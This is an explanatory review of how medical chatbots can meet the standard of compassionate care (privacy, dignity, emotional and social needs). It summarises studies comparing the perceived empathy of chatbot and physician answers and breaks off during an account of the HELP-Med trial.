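# Compassionate care from medical chatbots: privacy, dignity and emotional needs

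## What does compassionate care ask of a medical chatbot?

Compassionate care is the part of medicine concerned with the person who has the illness. It includes earning the patient's trust, keeping confidences, respecting dignity (the worth someone has simply as a person), and responding to fear and practical trouble as well as to disease. For most of medicine's history, only people gave such care. Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce language from large amounts of text, now answer patients too. A medical chatbot is any LLM system that converses with patients or the public about health, whether its developer built it for medicine or for general use.

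Patients meet these systems in three ways. Many type a symptom or a test result into a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT. No clinician sees the exchange, and the chatbot often has only what the patient types. Others use a chatbot that a hospital or practice runs on its own website or patient portal, where the clinic can connect it to the patient's record and to a nurse. Patients may also write to their doctor and receive a reply that a model drafted and the doctor edited. *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 count of more than 150,000 clinicians, at over 150 institutions, who had AI help with patient messages.

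In their survey *Large Language Models for Medicine*, Zheng, Gan and colleagues (2024) list seven characteristics of medicine that medical LLMs must match, starting with compassionate care. They write that medicine involves establishing trust, respecting patients' rights and dignity, and attending to the psychological and social side of illness, so a medical LLM must respect privacy and address emotional and social needs. The passage adds little else and includes no test for compassionate care. Elsewhere, the survey reports many scores, including Google's Med-PaLM's 67.2% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It also describes a rating scheme for the Chinese model BenTsao that covers safety, usability and smoothness. A model could do well on both measures and still treat patients coldly.

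### Empathy, sympathy and compassion

Clinicians and researchers often treat "sympathy", "empathy" and "compassion" as synonyms. Sinclair, Beamer and colleagues (2017) examined whether patients do too in *Sympathy, empathy, and compassion*. They interviewed 53 people in a large urban hospital who had advanced cancer and a life expectancy of less than six months. A research nurse not involved in their care talked with each of them for about an hour, and the team sorted the transcripts into themes.

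Patients disliked sympathy, which they described as pity from someone who keeps a distance and is mostly relieving their own discomfort. They said it left them demoralised or patronised. The researchers give ordinary phrases as examples, such as "I'm so sorry" and "This must be awful". Empathy meant coming close enough to understand the patient's particular situation and to feel something of it too. A typical opening is "Help me to understand your situation", and patients said that empathy left them feeling heard. Compassion included empathy and added action, often a small act outside the job description, motivated by what patients most often called love. A typical phrase is "What can I do to improve your situation?" One patient said that compassion "is running over and getting a barf bag". Most of the patients preferred compassion to empathy.

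These people were near death, and 72% of them had at least some university education, which the researchers thought might have made the distinctions too intellectual. The interview guide also introduced compassion first and then had patients compare sympathy and empathy with it, which may have sharpened the distinctions. Still, the account has held up in other settings. In *Assessing the credibility and transferability of the patient compassion model*, researchers asked 20 patients with other life-limiting illnesses, in hospital, at home, in residential care and in a hospice, what compassion meant to them. They then showed these patients the model that Sinclair's team had built from the cancer interviews, and no new themes emerged. *Compassion in healthcare*, a scoping review, found twelve studies of patients' own views, in which the signs of compassion included listening, attentiveness,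 authenticity, warmth and help.

On this evidence, empathy means recognising and understanding another person's feelings and showing that understanding. Compassion means recognising another's suffering and being moved to relieve it. *Teaching empathy and compassion to healthcare providers in palliative care* divides empathy into affective (feeling what the other feels), cognitive (understanding it) and behavioural (communicating that understanding). Only behavioural empathy is visible in a chatbot's messages. There is a philosophical dispute over whether compassion requires feeling, but anyone can check the chatbot's behaviour without settling it.

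The patients' distinctions also show that judging chatbots by their tone can mislead. An LLM can easily produce "I'm so sorry you're going through this." Going by what Sinclair's patients said, this is close to plain sympathy, the response they liked least, and it becomes part of compassion only if understanding and help come with it.

### What the professional codes require

Doctors have a professional duty to meet this standard. The first principle in the American Medical Association's *AMA Principles of Medical Ethics* (2001) commits physicians to competent care "with compassion and respect for human dignity and rights", and the fourth commits them to safeguarding confidences and privacy within the law. The association describes its principles as standards of conduct, not laws. An opinion in its *AMA code of medical ethics* adds that patients have a right to courtesy, respect, dignity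 and "timely, responsive attention" to their needs.

*Good medical practice*, the professional standards published by the UK's General Medical Council, is more specific and so closer to something one could test. Medical professionals must respect every patient's dignity and right to privacy, and keep patient information confidential even after death. They must listen, acknowledge concerns, avoid assuming what will matter to a patient, and explain the reasons for their advice. They must be alert to signs of distress and take steps to relieve it whether or not a cure is possible. They must give clear, accurate and up-to-date information in a form the patient can understand, and should check that the patient has understood it.

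The General Medical Council's standards state that kindness does not mean agreeing to every request or withholding relevant information because it may upset someone. This is directly relevant to chatbots whose makers want users to like them. A chatbot that soothed a frightened patient by leaving out bad news would breach the duty of kindness, even if the patient found it warm.

### What clinicians' empathy does for patients

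Professional duty might be reason enough to care about empathy, but trials suggest that patients also do slightly better when their practitioners have trained in it. *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* re-examined seven randomised trials from an earlier systematic review, each comparing patients of practitioners who had trained in empathy with patients of practitioners who had not. The trials covered chronic pain, anxiety, distress among cancer patients, irritable bowel syndrome, and satisfaction after a primary care visit. The average effect was a standardized mean difference (SMD) of −0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32 to −0.03. An SMD is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores, and the minus sign here favours the trained practitioners. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.18 means that about 57 in 100 patients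 of trained practitioners do better than the average patient of an untrained one, compared with 50 in 100 if training had no effect.

The benefit is small, and the interval comes close to zero. The trials' results also varied more than chance would explain. The I² statistic, an estimate of how much of the variation between trials reflects real differences, was 55%. The researchers searched again in November 2018 and found no more eligible trials.

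More trials have measured satisfaction alone, and practitioner empathy seems fairly likely to improve it, but the size of the effect is uncertain. *The effect of practitioner empathy on patient satisfaction* (Keshtkar, Madigan and colleagues, 2024) found 14 randomised trials with 1,986 patients and 80 practitioners. Every trial pointed towards higher satisfaction. But five had a high risk of bias, the other nine raised some concerns, and reporting was so patchy that the reviewers drew no definite conclusion about the size of the effect.

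Experiments with invented cases can isolate a practitioner's manner from everything else in a consultation. In *Communicating the diagnosis of cancer or depression*, researchers used short videos of invented cases in which a practitioner gave one of the two diagnoses, either empathically or unempathically. Negative feelings rose after both versions, but by less after the empathic one (0.20 points on a mood scale) than after the unempathic one (0.54 points). The practitioner's manner accounted for about 4% of the variation in the change (partial η² = 0.04) and made no detectable difference to positive feelings. The diagnosis had a larger effect, with negative feelings rising by 0.71 points in the cancer group and 0.06 in the depression group.

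A 2026 simulation, *Dual attitudes toward doctors*, found a similar effect of empathic explanation on satisfaction with the conversation (partial η² = 0.06). The gain was clearest where the doctor made the decision arbitrarily. This result points to both a benefit and a risk for chatbots, since it suggests that kind words can make people more content with being left out of a choice that was theirs to make.

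Surveys of real patients yield far larger numbers, which deserve less weight. *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations* compared patients who rated their general practitioner's empathy high with those who rated it low. The high raters had 36 times the odds of being satisfied after face-to-face visits, and 20 times the odds after telephone calls. Their odds of feeling better able to understand and cope with their illness were about six times as high in both settings. But the same patients rated both empathy and outcomes at the same time, and someone who leaves a visit pleased will tend to rate everything highly. The telephone figures are still useful for thinking about chatbots because they suggest that patients can perceive empathy without seeing a face, although a voice conveys much that text does not.

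The same doubt applies to longer follow-up. In The DO's *Compassionate care*, an investigator in a study of chronic back pain reports that patients of very empathic physicians had less pain, less disability and better quality of life over twelve months. Schwenk, an emeritus professor of family medicine at the University of Nevada, pointed out that patients whose pain was easing for other reasons may have rated their physicians more kindly, and questioned whether the small average differences matter clinically. The University of Leicester's *Hospitals who prioritise empathy are safer, healthier and cheaper to run* reports that English hospital trusts with more "system empathy" had 76% higher odds of a good safety rating. The system empathy index includes staffing levels and leadership quality, so a well-run hospital would score well on both empathy and safety whatever its staff said to patients.

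All of this evidence concerns human clinicians. A patient may respond to a doctor's words partly because a busy person took the trouble to say them. If so, the same words from a chatbot could help less, and trials of clinicians cannot show whether they do.

### What patients notice, and how to measure it

A requirement for compassion has to specify which behaviours count. Marks, Baptista and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Machine Learning to Identify Physician Actions Associated with Patient Experience of Compassion*, surveying 1,025 patients in two US emergency departments. Each patient completed a five-question compassion scale, scored from 5 to 20, and then reported whether the physician had taken each of 27 actions.

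At the larger site, patients who said that the physician had listened carefully gave compassion scores 5.7 points higher than the rest. Scores were 4.7 points higher when the physician took concerns seriously and 4.5 points higher when the physician stayed focused on the patient. Stock phrases of empathy were associated with much smaller differences, 1.7 points for saying something like "anyone would feel upset" and 1.2 for naming the emotion ("You seem sad"). Scores were half a point higher when the physician sat down.

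The ranking should be read cautiously because "listened carefully" is already partly a judgement of the physician's compassion, so a strong link is unsurprising. A survey taken at one moment also cannot show that any of these behaviours caused the higher scores, and the nine best predictors together explained only about a third of the variation. Validating emotions was more strongly linked with compassion among women than among men, and asking about worries was more strongly linked with it among Black patients than among white patients. Even so, the pattern is awkward for chatbot design, because an LLM can most easily reproduce the behaviours with the weakest links, using stock phrases.

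A chatbot cannot make eye contact or sit beside a patient. *Unlikely Storyteller*, a study of medical advice from LLMs, describes how empathy in text depends almost entirely on wording and order. It separates explicit support (acknowledging a worry, offering reassurance) from validation (treating the emotion as understandable), since a reply can contain either without the other. Listening is distinct from both and shows in whether the reply uses what the patient wrote.

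A common measure of doctors' empathy is the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) scale, on which patients rate ten behaviours. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (Muthukumar, 2025) describes these as including letting patients tell their story, being interested in them as a whole person and fully understanding their concerns. *How empathic is your healthcare practitioner?* (Howick, Steinkopf and colleagues, 2017) relied on the scale when pooling patient surveys from many studies. Most of its questions would also make sense for a chatbot, though a patient might reasonably object to rating a chatbot's interest in her as a person.

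The Sinclair Compassion Questionnaire was developed from the interview research with cancer patients. Patients rate their agreement with fifteen statements, or five in the short form. Because the questionnaire is based on patients' definition of compassion, it gives weight to action, whereas an empathy scale may measure only understanding. The scale that Marks and colleagues used is quicker, but at least half of patients gave their doctors the full 20 points, so it would be hard to use it to distinguish a good chatbot from a very good one.

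Medical schools also test students without asking real patients. In an objective structured clinical examination, a student talks with an actor playing a patient while an examiner marks a checklist. Many of the items come from communication guides. SPIKES, a guide for breaking bad news, has six steps: prepare the setting, find out what the patient already understands, ask how much she wants to know, give the information, respond to her emotions, and agree on a plan. The Calgary-Cambridge Guide covers the whole consultation. According to Barone and colleagues, few LLM studies have included either guide in their prompts.

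Who rates a chatbot's compassion matters a great deal. *Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care*, a 2026 review of training for health professionals, found more consistent gains in self-reports and course tests than in the empathy that patients felt. Research on chatbots mostly measures perceived empathy, which is how empathetic a reader judges a reply to be, regardless of what produced it. Muthukumar's "Chatbot Compassion Quotient" is one such measure. Thirty people from a crowdsourcing site rated each reply to nine scenarios from 1 to 5. Longer replies tended to get higher marks, so the score may partly measure length, and it comes from people who had nothing at stake.

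A test of compassionate care should score courtesy and empathy separately, because a chatbot can be polite without showing empathy. *Challenges of GPT-3-based Conversational Agents for Healthcare* (Lechner, Lahnala and colleagues, 2023) based an early test on the Declaration of Geneva, a modern pledge for physicians, and Carl Rogers's patient-centred therapy. Eight members of the researchers' university lab rated answers to real patients' questions without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale from −1 to 1, a small GPT-3 model with further training on medical dialogues scored 0.56 for politeness and 0.06 for empathy, while doctors scored 0.71 and 0.35. One typical reply from the model welcomed the patient to the service, suggested urinary stones, recommended a scan and said it hoped to have answered the query. It was courteous throughout but expressed no concern. Models have improved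 greatly since then, but the distinction still holds.

### From requirement to behaviour

A questionnaire cannot cover the whole standard, because patients can report whether they felt heard but cannot see where their information went afterwards, or whether another patient with the same illness got a better answer. For each element that Zheng and colleagues name, the table below gives a behaviour, a breach and a measure. Many of the behaviours are adapted from the duties that the General Medical Council sets for doctors.

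| Element | What is required | What would breach it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Make plain that the patient is talking to a program; give accurate information; admit uncertainty | Posing as a clinician; false reassurance; invented facts | Clinicians check answers against guidelines; testers ask the chatbot whether it is human |
| Rights | Set out the options, including a second opinion or no treatment; leave the choice to the patient | Pressing one course of action; hiding an option | Examiner's checklist; patients' ratings of how far they felt in control |
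| Dignity | Treat every patient as a capable adult, with equal courtesy and effort | Blame or condescension; poorer answers for some groups | Identical vignettes that differ only in who the patient is |
| Privacy | Ask only for details that the task needs; keep them to uses that fit a medical setting | Asking for a name without need; passing health details to advertisers; revealing them to another user | Audit of where the data go; deliberate attempts to extract secrets |
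| Emotional needs | Pick up the feeling, ask about it, respond to it; bring in a person when there is danger | Ignoring stated fear; stock sympathy; missing a hint of suicide | CARE or Sinclair questionnaire after real use; vignettes with planted cues |
| Social needs | Find out about work, money and home life; fit the advice to them; offer a next step that the patient can take | Advice that she cannot follow; assuming that family will help | Vignettes with a practical obstacle; follow-up on whether the patient got help |

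The requirements in these rows conflict with one another. A chatbot has to ask about home and work to meet social needs, and every answer adds to the private information held about the patient. Comforting a patient can also make the chatbot's answers less accurate. A system could therefore do well on one row by failing another, and a single compassion score would not show the failure.

### A biopsy result at night

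Suppose a woman had a biopsy last week. At eleven at night, her phone shows that the result is in her online record. She opens it and reads the word "carcinoma". The clinic is closed. She tells a consumer chatbot that her result says carcinoma, that she is scared, and that she has not told the sister she lives with and cannot easily take time off work.

A poor reply might read: "I'm so sorry to hear this. It must be awful. Carcinoma is a malignant neoplasm of epithelial origin, and management may include surgical resection, systemic chemotherapy or radiotherapy, depending on histological grade and stage. Please consult your healthcare provider promptly, and lean on your family for support at this difficult time."

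The reply opens with two phrases that fit what patients described as sympathy, and the rest doesn't address her situation, though nothing in it is false and a quick reader might call it caring. It tells her to turn to her family one message after she wrote that her sister does not know. It tells her to see someone promptly but doesn't address the job that makes this hard. It also lists chemotherapy, at night, when she is frightened and nobody knows yet whether she will need it.

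A good reply might read: "That is a frightening word to read alone at night. Carcinoma is a kind of cancer. The word doesn't show how far it has gone or how well treatment would work. Your doctor can tell you more from the full report and your other results. I'm an AI program and can't do that, but I can explain the wording if you type in the diagnosis line without your name or hospital number. You don't have to decide anything tonight. Would you like help with a short note to the clinic, asking for a phone call before or after work? Whether and when you tell your sister is up to you. What is worrying you most right now?"

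This version honestly confirms that the word means cancer and claims nothing beyond the evidence. It uses all four things she wrote. The request to leave out her name protects her privacy without weakening the explanation. The note to the clinic is the closest a consumer chatbot can come to taking action, and the closing question gives her a chance to mention another fear, perhaps about money or a parent who died of cancer.

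The two replies also differ in how hard they are to read. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, a standard formula, estimates the number of years of US schooling that a text demands:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The poor reply's sentence about carcinoma has 24 words and 62 syllables, which puts it at about grade 24. The good reply makes the same point in two sentences with 23 words and 28 syllables, at about grade 3. The formula suits longer passages, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap is real and also appears outside this invented example. Barone and colleagues measured grade levels of up to about 17 in answers from large models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, against 11 to 12.5 in physicians' answers. Instructing GPT-5 to write with empathy lowered its level by as much as 6.9 grades.

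A tester can make the case harder by having the woman type only that her result says carcinoma and ask what it means. She then mentions her fear, her sister and her job only if the chatbot asks.

What counts as action also depends on where she types. A clinic's own chatbot could send her message to a nurse and book a call outside her working hours, so only telling her to ring in the morning would fall short. If she writes to her doctor and a model drafts the answer, a clinician who can read the full report is responsible for it, but it will probably not reach her until the next day. The consumer chatbot answers within seconds but can do nothing for her outside the conversation, so it has to offer a step she can take herself.

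## Are chatbots' written answers more empathetic than clinicians'?

In studies where people rate written answers from both chatbots and clinicians, the chatbot usually scores higher for empathy. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) reported the first well-known result of this kind in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer the public. In December 2022 they pasted each question into ChatGPT, then three weeks old and running on the GPT-3.5 model. Three clinicians from a team of five read each question with both answers, unlabelled and in random order, and rated the "empathy or bedside manner" of each answer from 1 to 5.

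ChatGPT's answers averaged 4 ("empathetic") or higher across the three ratings in 45.1% of cases, compared with 4.6% for the physicians' answers. The mean score was 3.65 for ChatGPT and 2.15 for the physicians. The clinicians who rated the answers also preferred ChatGPT's overall in 78.6% of their 585 evaluations.

Two published examples suggest that the raters counted thoroughness as a form of empathy. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician wrote "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, described how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, listed the symptoms that would need a doctor and added that blindness was unlikely. The raters gave ChatGPT's answer 4.67 for empathy and the physician's 2.33. Another person had run into a metal bar and had a lump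 on the head. The physician listed eight warning signs and said to rush to an emergency room if any appeared within a day. ChatGPT gave a similar list at greater length and advised rest. Its answer expressed no sympathy and never mentioned worry, but the empathy scores were again 4.67 for ChatGPT and 2.33 for the physician.

All five raters had also co-written the paper, which the researchers acknowledge could have biased them. No patients took part in the rating, though later accounts have sometimes suggested otherwise. For example, *Large Language Models and Empathy* (Sorin, Brin and colleagues, 2024), a review of the first year's studies, reported that patients had preferred the chatbot's answers.

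### The pooled result

Many similar comparisons followed. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, searched for them up to November 2024 and found 15 that used real patients' questions or messages. Thirteen favoured at least one chatbot, and the other two, both in dermatology, favoured the human answers.

The reviewers could pool 13 of the 15 studies. They left out one of the dermatology studies, which tested Google's Med-PaLM 2 and gave no usable figures, and an oncology study that tested several models on the same questions. The pooled standardised mean difference was 0.87 in favour of the chatbots (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which Howcroft and colleagues describe as roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

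A worked example makes the figure easier to picture. Suppose that the chatbots' scores and the clinicians' scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the chatbots' average is 0.87 spreads higher. Pick one answer from each group at random and subtract the clinician's score from the chatbot's. On average the result is 0.87, but the difference between two random scores varies more than a single score does, by a factor of √2. The chance that the chatbot's answer has the higher score is therefore

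P = Φ(0.87 ÷ √2) = Φ(0.62) ≈ 0.73

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The chatbot's answer would win about 73 times in 100 and the clinician's about 27 times. This SMD is much larger than the 0.18 from trials of empathy training for clinicians, but those trials measured how patients fared, and these studies measured what readers thought of a text.

The results behind the average also varied widely, with an I² of 97%, compared with 55% in the trials of empathy training. The table gives some of the individual results.

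| Questions | Who wrote the human answers | SMD (positive favours the chatbot) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' complaints | Patient relations officers | 2.08 |
| Reddit health forum (Ayers and colleagues) | Volunteer physicians | 1.91 |
| German question-and-answer website | Physicians | 1.44 |
| Autism, on a paid Chinese platform | Physicians | 0.80 |
| Messages to an internal medicine clinic | The patients' own physicians, nurses and staff | 0.48 |
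| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | 0.15 |
| Dermatology | The patients' own dermatologists | −0.99 |

The nine pooled studies that used GPT-4 had an average effect of 1.03. Howcroft and colleagues estimate that the true effects varied between these studies with a variance (τ²) of 0.19. These figures imply that the true effect in a new setting would probably fall between about −0.1 and 2.1 (the 95% prediction interval). A hospital that used GPT-4 to answer its own patients' messages could therefore have expected anything from no advantage to a very large one. The four GPT-3.5 studies averaged 0.51, with an interval that included zero (−0.14 to 1.16), but the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

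The clinicians' relationship with the patient may explain part of the spread. Clinicians answered their own patients, with access to the records, in only two of the 15 studies (the internal medicine and dermatology rows), and both fall well below the average. These two studies most resemble ordinary care, but they are too few to settle the matter.

The measures were also weak. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated scales, in most cases a single question. According to Howcroft and colleagues, *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, the German comparison, asked raters, "How empathetic or friendly is the response?" A reply can be friendly without showing any understanding, so a high score on that question is hard to interpret. Another study asked raters to judge compassion on a scale from "very unsympathetic" to "very sympathetic", although Sinclair's patients sharply distinguished compassion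 from sympathy. Only the multiple sclerosis study used the validated CARE scale, and it found the smallest advantage for a chatbot in the pool. However, the study covered only four questions, so the scale may not explain the smaller advantage.

In all 15 studies, the raters were observers who had not asked the questions themselves. They included clinicians, students, lay people and patients with a relevant illness. A stranger can judge whether an answer about a lump sounds kind, but that judgment doesn't show whether the answer would have calmed the person who found the lump. Patients' ratings of empathy are also known to differ from clinicians'.

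### Length and time

In the Reddit study, ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words, and the physicians' averaged 52. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may have mistaken length for empathy, so they repeated the comparison with only the longer physician answers. Raters preferred the chatbot in 71.4% of evaluations when the physician's answer was longer than the median, and in 62.0% when it was in the longest quarter. They also still rated the chatbot's answers higher for empathy. But the longest quarter of physician answers started at about 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's answers had 168 or more, so the check did not compare answers of similar length.

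A study of questions about breast reconstruction, one of the 15 in Howcroft's review, came closer to isolating the effect of length by having ChatGPT write both full and brief answers. Medical students rated ChatGPT's answers, full and brief combined, as more empathetic than the surgical team's, but the brief answers alone had no statistically significant lead. The study was small and could easily have missed a moderate difference, but its result fits the idea that ChatGPT's lead comes partly from the length of its answers.

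Longer answers do not always do better. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared advice about medicines from ChatGPT and physicians. ChatGPT's answers had a median of 186 words against the physicians' 77, but the physicians did better overall. The study also showed that blinding can fail, as evaluators at three levels of expertise recognised 209 of 210 chatbot answers as AI-written. Researchers usually delete giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", but the style of ChatGPT's answers may have been enough to identify them. If raters in other studies could tell the difference as easily, their scores partly reflect what they think of AI.

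A related explanation is that physicians lack time. The doctors on r/AskDocs were answering strangers unpaid, perhaps between other tasks, and had no reason to expect that anyone would rate their manner. Doctors who are paid to answer seem to write more empathetically. In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 239 questions about autism from a paid consultation platform in China and had three senior physicians rate the answers. The raters judged 43.5% of the physicians' answers empathetic, against 62.3% of GPT-4's. The physicians' figure was lower than the chatbot's but about nine times the 4.6% on Reddit. The two studies differed in language, raters and method of counting, so the difference between the physicians' scores cannot be attributed to payment alone. ERNIE Bot, a Chinese model that the researchers had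 expected to do better than ChatGPT in Chinese, scored no higher than the physicians.

Whether a doctor's curt message comes from haste or indifference matters to a clinic, though it may not matter to the patient. If time is the cause, doctors could close much of the empathy gap with more time or with a draft to start from. Results with drafts are mixed so far. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a trial run of GPT-4 drafts among 162 clinical staff, who used about 20% of the drafts on average. Reading and writing times did not change, although staff reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. Some complained about the drafts' tone, which is surprising given how highly outside raters score such text.

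### When readers are told who wrote the answer

Most of these studies hid the source of each answer, but patients will often know it. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested how much knowing the source matters. They took 65 of the Reddit questions with the original answers from ChatGPT and the physicians. Each of 1,454 people recruited online read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer from 1 to 5. The researchers varied the true and stated sources independently, so some people read a chatbot's answer labelled as a physician's and others the reverse.

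| Mean empathy score | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A physician wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The wording of the answers affected ratings more than the label did. ChatGPT's answers scored about a point higher than the physicians' under either label. Labeling an answer as a physician's added between a quarter and a third of a point, whoever wrote it. Ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern. If a clinic labels every answer truthfully, the chatbot's lead is 0.72 points (3.30 versus 2.58). Other experiments have found a similar penalty for AI labels, including nine studies with 6,282 participants cited in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*.

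The lead was narrower than the 1.5 points that Ayers's clinicians recorded for the full set of answers. In a simpler paired analysis by Ruben and colleagues, it was narrower still, at 3.25 against 2.60. The researchers excluded about two in five of their 2,484 recruits, many of them perhaps for failing to recall who had supposedly written the answer, and ended with twice as many people in the "physician" groups as in the "chatbot" groups. The estimate of the label's effect therefore comes from people who noticed and remembered the label.

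Ruben's team also had eleven research assistants, who did not know that AI had written any of the answers, score each one on 13 features. The largest difference was that physicians' answers seemed far more rushed (2.42 against 1.11 on a three-point scale, a standardized difference of 1.82). ChatGPT's answers showed more signs of active listening (standardized difference 1.57), used more collaborative language (1.56) and more often encouraged follow-up (1.44). They also validated emotions more (0.79) and gave more reassurance (0.44), but by smaller margins. Marks and colleagues found a similar order among emergency patients, whose compassion scores were much more strongly linked to careful listening than to stock phrases.

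Features of the text, grouped into a few broad components, explained 62% of the variation in empathy scores among the physicians' answers but only 22% among ChatGPT's. For physicians, two components mattered: structure, and a relational component that combined warmth, listening and lack of hurry. Doctors can change all of these, so the results are as relevant to how to write to patients as they are to AI.

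Average ratings can conceal differences between individual answers. In one exchange that the researchers print, ChatGPT acknowledged a patient's fear, but only the physician addressed its cause. The patient, a 28-year-old waiting for tests for a narrowed aorta, had read that people with the untreated condition live to 35 on average. ChatGPT wrote that the anxiety was understandable, described the condition and its treatment, and suggested a mental health professional, but never mentioned the figure of 35. The physician explained that the figure applied to people who never get treatment, told the patient "YOU are not a statistic", and added that they should not expect sudden death from the condition without noticeable complications first.

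Ruben and colleagues warn that hurried, anonymous forum posts probably misrepresent how physicians write to their own patients. Their experiment shows that people can find ChatGPT's text empathetic even when they know its source, but it cannot show how that text would compare with a good doctor's letter.

### Newer reviews and newer models

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), a second meta-analysis, adds little to the case. It searched up to March 2025 and included ten studies, none of them a randomised trial and none with spoken dialogue. It pooled four of these and reported an SMD of 1.02 for empathy (95% interval 0.44 to 1.60). Three of the four were already in Howcroft's pool, with SMDs of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15, and the fourth found almost no difference. The plain average of these figures is about 0.6,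 so it is hard to see how the same studies could yield 1.02. Richter and colleagues say they had to estimate some missing statistics, which may explain the gap.

The new study in their pool is more informative than the total. It compared ChatGPT with gastroenterologists on questions about inflammatory bowel disease. Across 1,578 paired evaluations, mean empathy scores were 3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.95 for the specialists. Richter and colleagues suggest that the specialists may have written empathetic answers, leaving a chatbot little room to do better.

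Their review also includes studies in which patients rated the answers. In the German study, 64 patients gave GPT-4's answers a mean empathy score of 4.18 and the physicians' answers 2.70. The researchers had told GPT-4 to write as if it were a physician. In the multiple sclerosis study, 1,133 people with the disease rated ChatGPT 1.38 points higher than neurologists on the CARE scale, which runs from 10 to 50, and were about equally satisfied with both. Patients can share the clinicians' preference for chatbot answers, but the preference was slight in the largest group of patients.

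All of these studies used models that are now several generations old. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) returned to r/AskDocs with two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four doctors rated the models' answers to 50 recent questions, along with the most popular physician reply to each, on ten qualities including empathy. Both models received significantly fewer negative ratings for empathy than the physicians did. At least 90% of the ratings for Gemini agreed that its answers were empathetic. GPT-5 scored below 90% and did significantly worse than Gemini, although it is the newer model.

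The four doctors were members of the research team, and Cornelisse and colleagues state that the Reddit replies were examples of public advice, not a benchmark of physicians' performance. Gemini's success may also depend on the questions. When Barone and colleagues tried the same model on 50 questions chosen for their range of reading difficulty, it gave limited or incomplete answers so often that they could not finish evaluating it. They attribute this to questions that gave too little context.

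The advantage may also be smaller on harder subjects. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a 2026 study at a single hospital, compared explanations of end-of-life care in intensive care, written for invented scenarios. Thirty health professionals gave high empathy scores to 43.0% of the explanations that physicians wrote alone, 42.1% of those that AI wrote alone, and 85.2% of the AI drafts that a physician had revised. Evidently, either the physicians or the AI contributed something that the raters valued and the other had missed.

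There is much less evidence on spoken replies. Only one system in the 15 studies in Howcroft's review spoke its replies aloud, at a hospital reception desk, and the raters read transcripts. Tone, pauses and interruptions could make a chatbot seem more or less empathetic, but raters can't judge their effect from text.

### Beyond a single answer

The comparisons show that an LLM can write a message that seems understanding to many readers, including patients. The models mostly did this without being told to sound empathetic. That is a real gain for a patient who would otherwise get two hurried lines back from a clinic.

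Readers do not always prefer the more empathetic answer, though. In the Chinese study, the senior physicians gave GPT-4 the highest marks for empathy but chose a human physician's answer as the best in 46.9% of evaluations and GPT-4's in 34.9%. They found the physicians' answers more relevant and more useful. Many of the questions were requests for a specialist or a local service, and a kind reply that cannot name one does not meet the family's need.

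An empathetic tone also does not help patients recognise bad advice. Physicians in the German study marked a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful, but according to Richter and colleagues, the patients did not notice and rated those answers highly. ChatGPT made fewer harmful suggestions than the human experts did, so this risk is not limited to AI.

Some faults appear only in longer exchanges. Sorin and colleagues describe two studies in which ChatGPT kept repeating the same empathic phrases. In one of them, a simulation of psychiatric interviews, chatbots also asked fewer probing questions about symptoms than psychiatrists did. A rater who sees one reply per question would think "I understand how hard this is" perfectly good, because they would not see it repeated. The bowel disease study included some excerpts from consultations with several turns, and in those the raters found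 ChatGPT less empathetic than the gastroenterologists.

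## How do people fare when they actually talk with these systems?

In a real conversation, the patient has to decide what to mention, what to ask and how to interpret the answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people manage this with a chatbot's help. The trial, HELP-Med, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each worked through up to two of ten invented medical scenarios, as though the problem had come up at home.

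People chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the medical conditions they had in mind. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed unanimously on the right action for each, and four other doctors drew up the lists of relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, which mostly meant an internet search or what they already knew. Each group gave 600 answers.

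Having a chatbot did not help people name a relevant condition or choose a course of action. In each chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which means that no more than about 48% of its answers did so. It was also more likely to name the serious "red flag" conditions. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all answers to that question were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the case needed.

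### Where the information got lost

When the researchers gave each chatbot the full text of a scenario and the same questions, it nearly always named a relevant condition, but its advice on what to do was much less reliable.

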